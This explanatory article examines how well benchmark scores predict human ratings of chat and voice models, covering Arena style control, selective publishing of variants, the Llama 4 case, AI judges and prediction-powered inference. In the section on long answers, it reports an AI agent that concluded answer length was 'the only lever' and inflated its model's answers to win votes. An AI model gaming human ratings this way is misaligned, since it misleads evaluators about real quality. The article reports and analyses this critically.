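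Gan and colleagues do not report a reliability for their seven voice assistants, but one can estimate it from their published means and standard errors. The seven overall ratings have a variance of 0.328. Their squared standard errors average 0.017, which is how much variance chance should add. The reliability is therefore about 1 − 0.017/0.328, or 0.95. A score that captured true satisfaction perfectly would correlate with these ratings at about 0.97 on average, the square root of 0.95. In any one set of conversations, the correlation could range from about 0.95 to nearly 1.

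The plain average's correlation of 0.85 is well below this noise ceiling. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises it only to 0.87, so noise explains little of the difference between the plain average and the ratings. The regression's 0.978 is as high as we would expect from a perfect measure of satisfaction, which is another sign that in-sample predictions inflated it.

A high reliability across all seven models does not mean that the ratings separate each model from the next. The same standard errors give this comparison of neighbours in the ranking, where a gap needs to be about 1.96 times its standard error to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level:

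| Neighbouring models | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview and Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.32 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Omni | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Voxtral and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview and Ultravox | 0.34 | 0.21 | 1.6 |

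Of the six neighbouring pairs, only the top one passes. The other 15 pairs all pass, so the human order is uncertain for five of the 21 pairs. One of these five is GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Omni, which the plain average ranks in the opposite order from people, so the plain average may not be wrong about that pair. Given all the gaps, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order by chance is about half a pair, and the fitted weights led by only one pair on the full benchmark.

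Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a developer collects ratings of the same precision for variants of one model, whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The true variance is then 0.01 and the noise variance is still 0.017, so the reliability drops to 0.37 and the ceiling to 0.61. A proxy that looks weak on these variants might be excellent, but the developer would need many more conversations to find out.

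More conversations would reduce these errors, but they would not remove a preference that most raters share, or reveal one on which raters disagree.

### What averaging hides

People's ratings of response quality and overall satisfaction correlate at 0.77 across the 776 conversations and at 0.98 across the seven models' averages. The correlation between naturalness and task effectiveness rises more, from 0.53 to 0.95. Gan and colleagues attribute the uniformly high correlations between model averages to the small number of models and to averaging, which removes the variation between individual conversations.

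The published standard errors and the number of conversations per model imply that only about 13% of the variance in the overall marks is between models. The other 87% is between people who talked to the same model but had different tasks, tastes and luck. A proxy that predicted all seven models' averages perfectly would therefore correlate with individual marks at only about 0.36.

Averaging can even hide a preference that determines every rating. Suppose people who want short answers give a terse assistant 6 and a wordy one 2, and people who want long answers do the opposite. If the two groups are the same size, both assistants average 4. A regression on the averages would show no effect of length, although every user cares about it a lot.

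Arena's votes suggest that people differ greatly in what they value in a response. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 128,000 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much people value accuracy, various features of style, and particular models. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users varied widely in how much weight they gave it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of users.

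They then simulated a router, a program that picks which of ten models' answers to show. A router given only the request would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer 54% of the time. One also given the user's tastes would win 65% of the time, even though the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of several benchmarks, compared with Gemini's 70. These win rates are predictions from a statistical model of the votes, and nobody has tested the routers on live users. Still, a proxy fitted to average ratings could not show this gain, because it gives each model the same score for every user.

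### Long answers and formatting

Some tastes are common enough to survive the averaging. People tend to vote for longer answers with more lists and bold text, so Arena adjusts for them. This adjustment, style control, has been the default on its leaderboard since May 2025. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of model *a* beating model *b* become

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_a - R_b) + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k$$

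Each *z* compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, headers, list items or bold passages. If the answers have *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ of a feature, the software computes

$$\frac{f_a - f_b}{f_a + f_b}$$

and rescales the result by its spread over all votes. An answer of 300 tokens against one of 100, for example, gives 0.5 before rescaling. The software estimates the γ's from the votes at the same time as the ratings. A style-controlled rating then describes how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

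Huang and colleagues used this method for the ten agent-trained chat models in RSI Arena. They fitted the ratings to 795 votes from their own site, which works like Arena. A lead of one standard deviation in list items corresponded to about 51 rating points, compared with about 39 for bold passages and about 29 for length. The interval for length included zero, but long answers usually have more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate these effects using the votes.

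In the raw data, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

The table compares several scores with the human ratings before style control:

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.85 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 |
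| Median progress over 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

Only the first four exceed the chance threshold of about 0.65 for ten models. Answer length in tokens would have ranked the models about as well as the 12 benchmarks did.

The top two benchmarks in the table both use a language model to grade chat answers. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that such judges rate longer answers higher, as people do, so part of WildBench's 0.95 correlation may come from this shared bias. The bias can't explain all of it, because the correlation stayed clearly above chance after style control.

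The competition mathematics figures are weaker evidence than they look. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, and nine of the ten models solved 20% or fewer, so their ranking is partly luck. The tenth, trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, solved two thirds. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, and in 8.6% of its conversations with voters the reasoning used up the token limit, so the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

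Style control changed the size of the gaps between models much more than their order. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models fell from 365 points to 208. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, often gave very short answers. It gained 91 points but stayed last. NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model lost 88 points and no longer led the best of the ten. The correlation between benchmark progress and ratings barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

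A developer who fits a proxy therefore has to decide which rating to predict. Ratings without style control describe what people voted for, but a regression fitted to them will favour any benchmark on which wordy models happen to do well. Style-controlled ratings reduce that problem but may remove real quality, since an answer may be longer because it is complete. The data do not show how much of the preference for length is a preference for complete answers. Median answer length still correlated at 0.72 with the style-controlled ratings, which could mean that the better models also write more, or that the adjustment is too small.

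The risk grows once developers train on votes. When Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its model and three more days, one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. The median answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Across the ten models, the correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings fell to 0.30, though with so few models a drop of that size could be chance. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, so length was not the only way to improve.

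### Choosing which version people rate

Developers can also influence a rating by choosing which version of a model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million Arena votes and found 27 unreleased Meta variants on the site before the Llama 4 models came out, and ten from Google. A developer could test many variants and publish only the one with the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

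The highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck, as it is when variants are chosen by predicted rating. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing among variants of differing quality, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the text.

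Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the two copies' intervals overlap, so the difference is noise, and that the simulated gain depends on how much spread the researchers assumed between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high. Arena also said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and promised that after heavy testing it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

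*Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind Arena's estimate, distinguishes between picking a lucky variant and picking a better one. In a regression, only the part of the rating that comes from luck is an error. A rating for a variant that people really do prefer is a sound data point, provided that the benchmark scores come from the same variant. An error of 11 points changes the chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points, but it is about a quarter of the 45 points that separated first from 29th place in November 2026.

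Singh and colleagues' second concern was that some developers get far more of Arena's data than others. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Arena objected to the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The disagreement is largely about definitions, because the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

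Access to the data is useful because people repeat themselves. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 turned up again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests, with a language model as judge:

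| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that results from a fixed test without human votes are weak evidence about its leaderboard. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, though the researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match those from Arena's votes. If the effect carries over even in part, two models with the same MMLU score can have quite different ratings because of what their developers trained them on. A regression would attribute that difference to some other sub-score, giving it a weight that doesn't reflect its own effect on ratings.

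### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in fine print that the score belonged to an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies.

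The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, although many models above it had nearly the same score. Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably don't account for the whole difference. Style control's four features don't include emoticons or a chatty tone, for instance.

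Anyone who downloaded Maverick, ran benchmarks on it and looked up its Arena rating that week would have paired one model's sub-scores with another model's rating. One such row does little harm among hundreds of rated models, but among seven it can change every weight, as a much smaller error did in the maths and chat example.

The sub-scores in such a row may also come from different models. Meta denied training on test sets, but Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

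### Who is rating, and what they ask

Even accurate ratings of the right version reflect only the people who gave them and the requests they made. Gan and colleagues say that weights fitted to their English-speaking US raters would need refitting for other languages. Huang and colleagues recruited voters online and at an academic conference on language models. Arena's users lean towards software developers. Singh and colleagues mention that a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

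The mix of requests changes too. The share of Arena requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues tracked 243 public models and found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes without an official announcement, so their ratings reflect the requests of an earlier period. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the tasks changed reordered the ranking. Even if a regression takes all its ratings from one leaderboard, it may therefore compare models that were rated on different mixes of requests.

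Human ratings don't measure skills that the raters never test. When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena limited requests to 12,000 characters, so its votes didn't measure how well a model handles a long document. The Decoder describes a test of understanding long stories in which Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the time, an experimental version of Maverick ranked just below Gemini on Arena.

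The ratings can also miss safety. RSI Arena's voters mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and help with mathematics, so they seldom saw how a model handled a dangerous request. Huang and colleagues measured that separately with StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. The model trained by Grok 4.7 scored 34.4, about twice the base model's 16.9, yet it had the second-highest style-controlled rating of the ten models. Across all ten, the rank correlation between harmful help and those ratings works out at about zero. Such ratings give a regression no basis for putting weight on refusing harmful requests, so a model that stopped refusing them could keep the same predicted rating.

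## What can be done when few models have human ratings?

A developer with only seven rated models will usually gain more from new data than from a better regression. The new data can be ratings of single answers, votes from an AI judge, a few ratings of the new model, or ratings of more past models.

| Option | New data | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on rated answers | About 80 answers with human feedback | People judge the new model's answers by the same qualities as the rated ones |
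| Tie an AI judge to human votes | Judge votes on old and new models, human votes on old ones | The judge errs about the new model as it did about the old ones |
| Rate the new model a little | A few dozen ratings and many unrated conversations | The rated conversations are a random sample |
| Rate more past models | About 100 conversations per model | The relation between scores and ratings carries over to the next model |

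### Fitting on rated answers

Averaging turned 776 conversations with the voice assistants into seven rows. A regression on single answers keeps one row for each. Ryan and colleagues take this approach in AutoMetrics, a system they released in December 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes 17 metrics for the task, most of them instructions for an AI judge to score one quality of an answer.
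2. A search through these and a bank of 48 existing metrics picks the 30 whose descriptions best fit the task.
3. Partial least squares weights the 30 metrics against the human feedback. The system keeps the five with the largest weights and fits again.
4. It drops any metric of its own that has a negative weight, because it wrote them all to rise with quality.

The table gives Kendall rank correlations with human feedback on test answers, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In DnA-Eval, a language model chooses three criteria and their weights without human labels. MetaMetrics fits a flexible regression to a fixed set of existing metrics.

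| Task | AutoMetrics | AI judge alone | Best existing metric | DnA-Eval | MetaMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.246 | 0.042 | 0.127 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.327 | 0.260 | 0.204 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.193 | 0.232 | −0.214 |
| Code edits | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.074 | 0.353 | −0.119 |

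AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks, but it led the best rival by more than 0.03 only on product descriptions. Its lead there is 40% by these figures, although the abstract gives 33.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its correlation on travel plans fell to −0.034, while the judge alone reached 0.199. MetaMetrics did worse than chance on travel plans and product descriptions, the two tasks with the fewest training labels (37 and 57).

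Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of labels on three larger datasets, from 5 to 640 on two of them. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels. With fewer, they leave out the existing metrics, because a regression with many weak predictors and few labels fits chance correlations.

Eighty labels may still provide little information about a new model. If they come from four chatbots, with 20 answers each, the regression has 80 values of answer length to learn from, but only four values of a trait that all of one chatbot's answers share, such as its tone.

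Answer length can also relate to ratings differently within and between chatbots. Each chatbot may ramble when it is unsure, so people dislike its longer answers, even though the chatbots that write more overall are better. A formula fitted mainly to differences within chatbots would then give a new chatbot a lower score for being thorough. Testing the formula on held-out models could reveal this problem, but Ryan and colleagues' main experiments don't include such a test. They warn that their metrics may generalize only as far as the data allow.

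### Tying an AI judge to human votes

A developer can use an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers, to collect thousands of votes on a new model before any person has tried it. The judge's votes differ from people's, so the developer first has to measure the difference on models that both the judge and people have rated.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, describe the votes of judge *m* with this formula:

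$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(c_m(\theta_a - \theta_b) + h_m(x_a, x_b)\big)$$

The θ's are the models' scores with human voters, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The number *c* measures how strongly a difference that people see affects the judge's choice. The function *h* is the judge's bias, which depends on features *x* of the two answers, such as length.

Human votes on past models give the θ's, and the judge's votes on the same models then give *c* and *h*. The new model's score is the θ that best fits the judge's votes on it, after a correction for errors in the earlier steps. Suppose a judge with *c* = 1.5 prefers the new model to an old one 80% of the time, after allowing for bias. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.92, or a lead of about 160 Arena points. Without dividing by *c*, the estimated lead would be 241 points.

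Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 20 Arena models and 32,980 prompts, with 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 votes from AI judges. They hid the human votes for one model at a time and predicted its rating. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.182, or about 32 Arena points. Pooling human and AI votes as if they came from the same population gave an error of 50 points. The method's predicted rank differed from the human rank by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method.

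The nominal 95% intervals were less successful. They should have missed about one model in 20, but they missed six. This may be partly because the human scores used for checking also contain errors, which the intervals don't account for.

More judge votes cannot entirely replace human ones. If every θ doubled and every *c* halved, with the biases unchanged, the judges would vote as before, so only human votes can determine the scale of θ. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of judge votes from 1,000 to 16,000. The variance due to the judge votes shrank substantially, but the variance due to the human votes hardly changed. The method also assumes that the features capture all of a judge's bias. If a judge favours the new model for some other reason, the method counts that as quality.

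Kargi and Salinas (2026) use a simpler correction in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. The judge scores both answers on six criteria. They then convert the difference *s* between the answers' average scores into a win probability, σ(β*s*), where β is a single fitted number. A narrow preference then counts as perhaps 55% of a win instead of a whole one. They fit β to human votes that don't involve the held-out model, then compute Bradley-Terry scores from the probabilities.

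Over 55 held-out Arena models and eight judges, this cut the average error from 45.9 points to 17.9. AI judges separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than people do, so counting each win in full spreads the scores too far apart. Correcting this general fault probably accounts for much of the gain. Counting every clear win as 75% of a win, whatever the score difference, did just as well, with an error of 17.5. But Kargi and Salinas picked that percentage after seeing the errors, which a developer with an unrated model could not do.

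Because β is a single number, it needs few rated models. In a separate test, fitting it on five models gave an error of 19.2 points, compared with 17.8 on 44 models. The intervals need more. Kargi and Salinas use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} \pm \hat{q}\,\widehat{SE}_{\text{new}}$$

*SE* is the standard error from resampling the judge's votes. To find *q*, the method divides each calibration model's error by its own *SE* and sorts the ratios from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage with *n* calibration models, *q* is the ratio at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 27 models, that is the second largest ratio.

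The method's coverage guarantee applies to new models from the same population, but a small *n* limits the coverage level. Seven calibration models allow at most 87.5% coverage, while 90% requires nine models and 95% requires 19. In Kargi and Salinas's tests, the intervals covered 92% to 96% of models, with typical total widths of 74 to 143 points depending on the judge. Even the smallest of these widths exceeds the 45-point gap between first and 29th place on Arena, so the interval for a model estimated near the middle of that gap would include both places.

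Any proxy looks better over a wide range of models than among close rivals. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) measured how consistently each of 24 models picked the same winners when acting as a judge. This consistency, which can be measured without human votes, had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena scores, but the correlation was 0.12 among the strongest models.

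### A few ratings of the new model

Rating the new model directly may cost less than a developer expects. The standard errors in Gan and colleagues' study imply that ratings of one voice assistant have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the average rating from 15 conversations has a standard error of 0.36 points. For a typical new assistant, that is about as accurate as a prediction from the plain average. Paying the participants would cost $41 to $60 at the study's rates.

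A proxy can make those ratings more precise without biasing them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve a method called prediction-powered inference. For an average rating, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \omega\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\right)$$

The first term is the average of *n* human ratings. The bracket compares the proxy's average prediction *f* on *N* unrated conversations with its average on the rated ones. The number ω is the weight given to that comparison.

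Suppose 30 people rate a new assistant and give it 4.30 on average. The developer also has 600 conversations without ratings. The proxy predicts an average of 4.60 for the rated conversations and 4.40 for the others, so the rated ones were probably easier than usual. If ω is 0.57, the estimate becomes 4.30 + 0.57 × (4.40 − 4.60) = 4.19.

A proxy that was one point too high would give 5.60 and 5.40, and the estimate would still be 4.19. Errors that vary between conversations don't cause bias either. If both sets of conversations come from the same pool, any fixed proxy has the same expected average in each, so the bracket is zero on average. A bad proxy only adds noise, which a smaller ω limits.

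How much the proxy helps depends on its correlation *r* with people's marks across conversations. With the best ω, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

as Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, show for large samples. For the example, with predictions as spread out as the marks, this gives:

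| Correlation with single marks | Best ω | Standard error | Ratings needed without a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 131 |

If the proxy were useless and the developer set ω to 1, the standard error would rise from 0.26 to 0.37. PPI++ avoids this by estimating the best ω from the data, although 30 ratings give only a rough estimate. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, an older method from research on missing data, gives the same formula with ω fixed at 1/(1 + *n*/*N*).

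Current AI judges may help only as much as a modest number of extra human votes would. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes in Arena data. If wins and losses are evenly split and there are no ties, that is a correlation of 0.37, which helps at most as much as collecting about 16% more human votes.

The same correction also works on benchmarks, where ordinary regressions fail on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues used the augmented version to estimate full benchmark scores from 50 items. It had 30.4% less error than a plain average of those items for models like the earlier ones, and 12.6% less for stronger models. With 200 items, it reduced the error for stronger models by only 2.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found that it was the only structured method that did no worse than a plain average on stronger models.

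The guarantee depends on how the developer collects the ratings:

- The rated conversations have to be a random sample. If only annoyed users leave a rating, the estimate will be too low.
- The proxy must not learn from the ratings that correct it. Vadlamani and colleagues split the ratings into groups and correct each group with a proxy that learned from the others.
- Choosing what to rate next in the light of earlier votes needs a different formula, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

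The method also needs a prediction for every conversation, but a regression on models predicts only one number for each model. Both averages in the bracket are then equal, and the estimate is just the mean of the ratings. The developer could instead average the regression's prediction with the mean rating, but part of its error would carry over. If the prediction is 0.8 points too high and gets half the weight, the result is 0.4 points too high.

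Unrated conversations also have to be cheap. They are cheap for a live chatbot, which produces them all day. But in a study like Gan and colleagues', each conversation would take a paid participant ten minutes, and asking for a rating at the end would add almost nothing to the cost.

### Which models to rate next

A developer who can afford to rate one more past model should usually avoid a near-copy of a rated one. The theory of experimental design measures how much each candidate would teach the regression. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) gives the criterion with a ridge penalty:

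$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(\lambda I + \sum_{m \in S} x_m x_m^\top\big)^{-1}\Big]$$

*S* is the set of rated models, and each *x* is a model's list of centred sub-scores. The trace, tr, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and it is proportional to the remaining uncertainty in the weights. The formula doesn't use any ratings, so the developer can compute it before paying any raters.

In the maths and chat example, with lambda at 100, models A, B and C leave a total of 0.012. The table shows how much one more rating would reduce this uncertainty, and how much it would reduce the uncertainty about two kinds of future model:

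| Model to rate | Maths, chat | Both weights | Next all-rounder (80, 90) | Next model like D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update of B | 51, 61 | less than 0.1% | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| Stronger all-rounder | 70, 80 | 10% | 62% | 10% |
| D | 90, 60 | 65% | 15% | 91% |

Rating the update of B would add almost no information to the regression, because every formula that fits B already predicts the update's rating. Rating D would give the most information about the weights, since D is the only candidate that separates the effect of maths from that of chat. But if the developer expects the next releases to be all-rounders, rating the stronger all-rounder would help more than rating D.

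*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used a related criterion to choose models for predicting benchmark results. Sets chosen this way did much better than random ones, and 12 models were enough to capture the main trends. Finding the best set is hard when there are many candidates, but Gan and colleagues' eleven unrated models form only 165 possible sets of three, so a computer can try them all.

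The criterion assumes that the formula is linear and that all ratings are equally reliable. A model may also be unusual only because of a software fault, and its rating would then be of little use for predicting the next release's rating.

### Refitting after new releases

A formula's prediction intervals can become unreliable for newer models even when its predictions remain about as accurate. Kargi and Salinas took β from one collection of Arena votes and applied it to another with newer models. For five judges, the average error was 23.9 points, only slightly worse than the 23.0 after refitting β. But the old 90% intervals covered only 71.2% of the newer models. Recomputing the margins from errors on the newer models raised coverage to 94.0%.

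In another test, they fitted everything on models that appeared before a cutoff in May 2025 and predicted the ratings of later models. The intervals contained the actual ratings of 93% of the later models, and the average error was 25 points. These models appeared soon after the cutoff, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a proxy would work after a year without updates.

The developer should therefore rate a few models from each wave of releases and refit. Keeping every old model in the fit may not be best. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), on predicting large training runs from small ones, finds that extra data can make predictions worse if the formula is wrong and the extra points follow a different trend. The developer can check this by predicting the latest wave's ratings twice, with and without the oldest models in the fit.

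Each prediction should be saved with its date, the weights, the list of items and the version of any AI judge. Once a model's rating has been used to fit the weights, only a prediction made before that is a fair test. The judge's version matters because Ryan and colleagues found that metrics written with one language model work less well when another runs them.

Predictions from different versions of the formula are not comparable. If a new model's predicted rating is 4.3 with the new weights and its predecessor's was 4.1 with the old ones, the gain may come entirely from the refit. Applying the new weights to the predecessor's stored sub-scores shows whether it does.

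### A working procedure

For a developer who has about seven rated models, the steps could be:

1. Before looking at the ratings, combine the benchmarks into about three scores that reflect what users do. Start from their plain average, or use a strong penalty towards equal weights.
2. Hold out each rated model in turn and record the average error in rating points. If the formula does no better than guessing the mean, stop there and collect ratings.
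3. Freeze the weights and the items. For each new model, save the prediction before anyone rates it.
4. Check how far the new model lies from the rated ones, and how much the formulas that fit them equally well disagree about it.
5. Use the prediction alone only if the decision would be the same after an error of the usual size. Dropping a training version that scores a full point below its predecessor may pass this test.
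6. Buy fresh ratings if the decision is closer than that, if the model is stronger than all the rated ones or has a new design, or if its developer trained it on the benchmark's items. Do the same if recent predictions have mostly missed in one direction. For a voice assistant, telling a rating 0.3 points above a release threshold from one exactly at the threshold takes about 84 conversations.
7. Add the new ratings to the table, refit, and give the formula a new version number.
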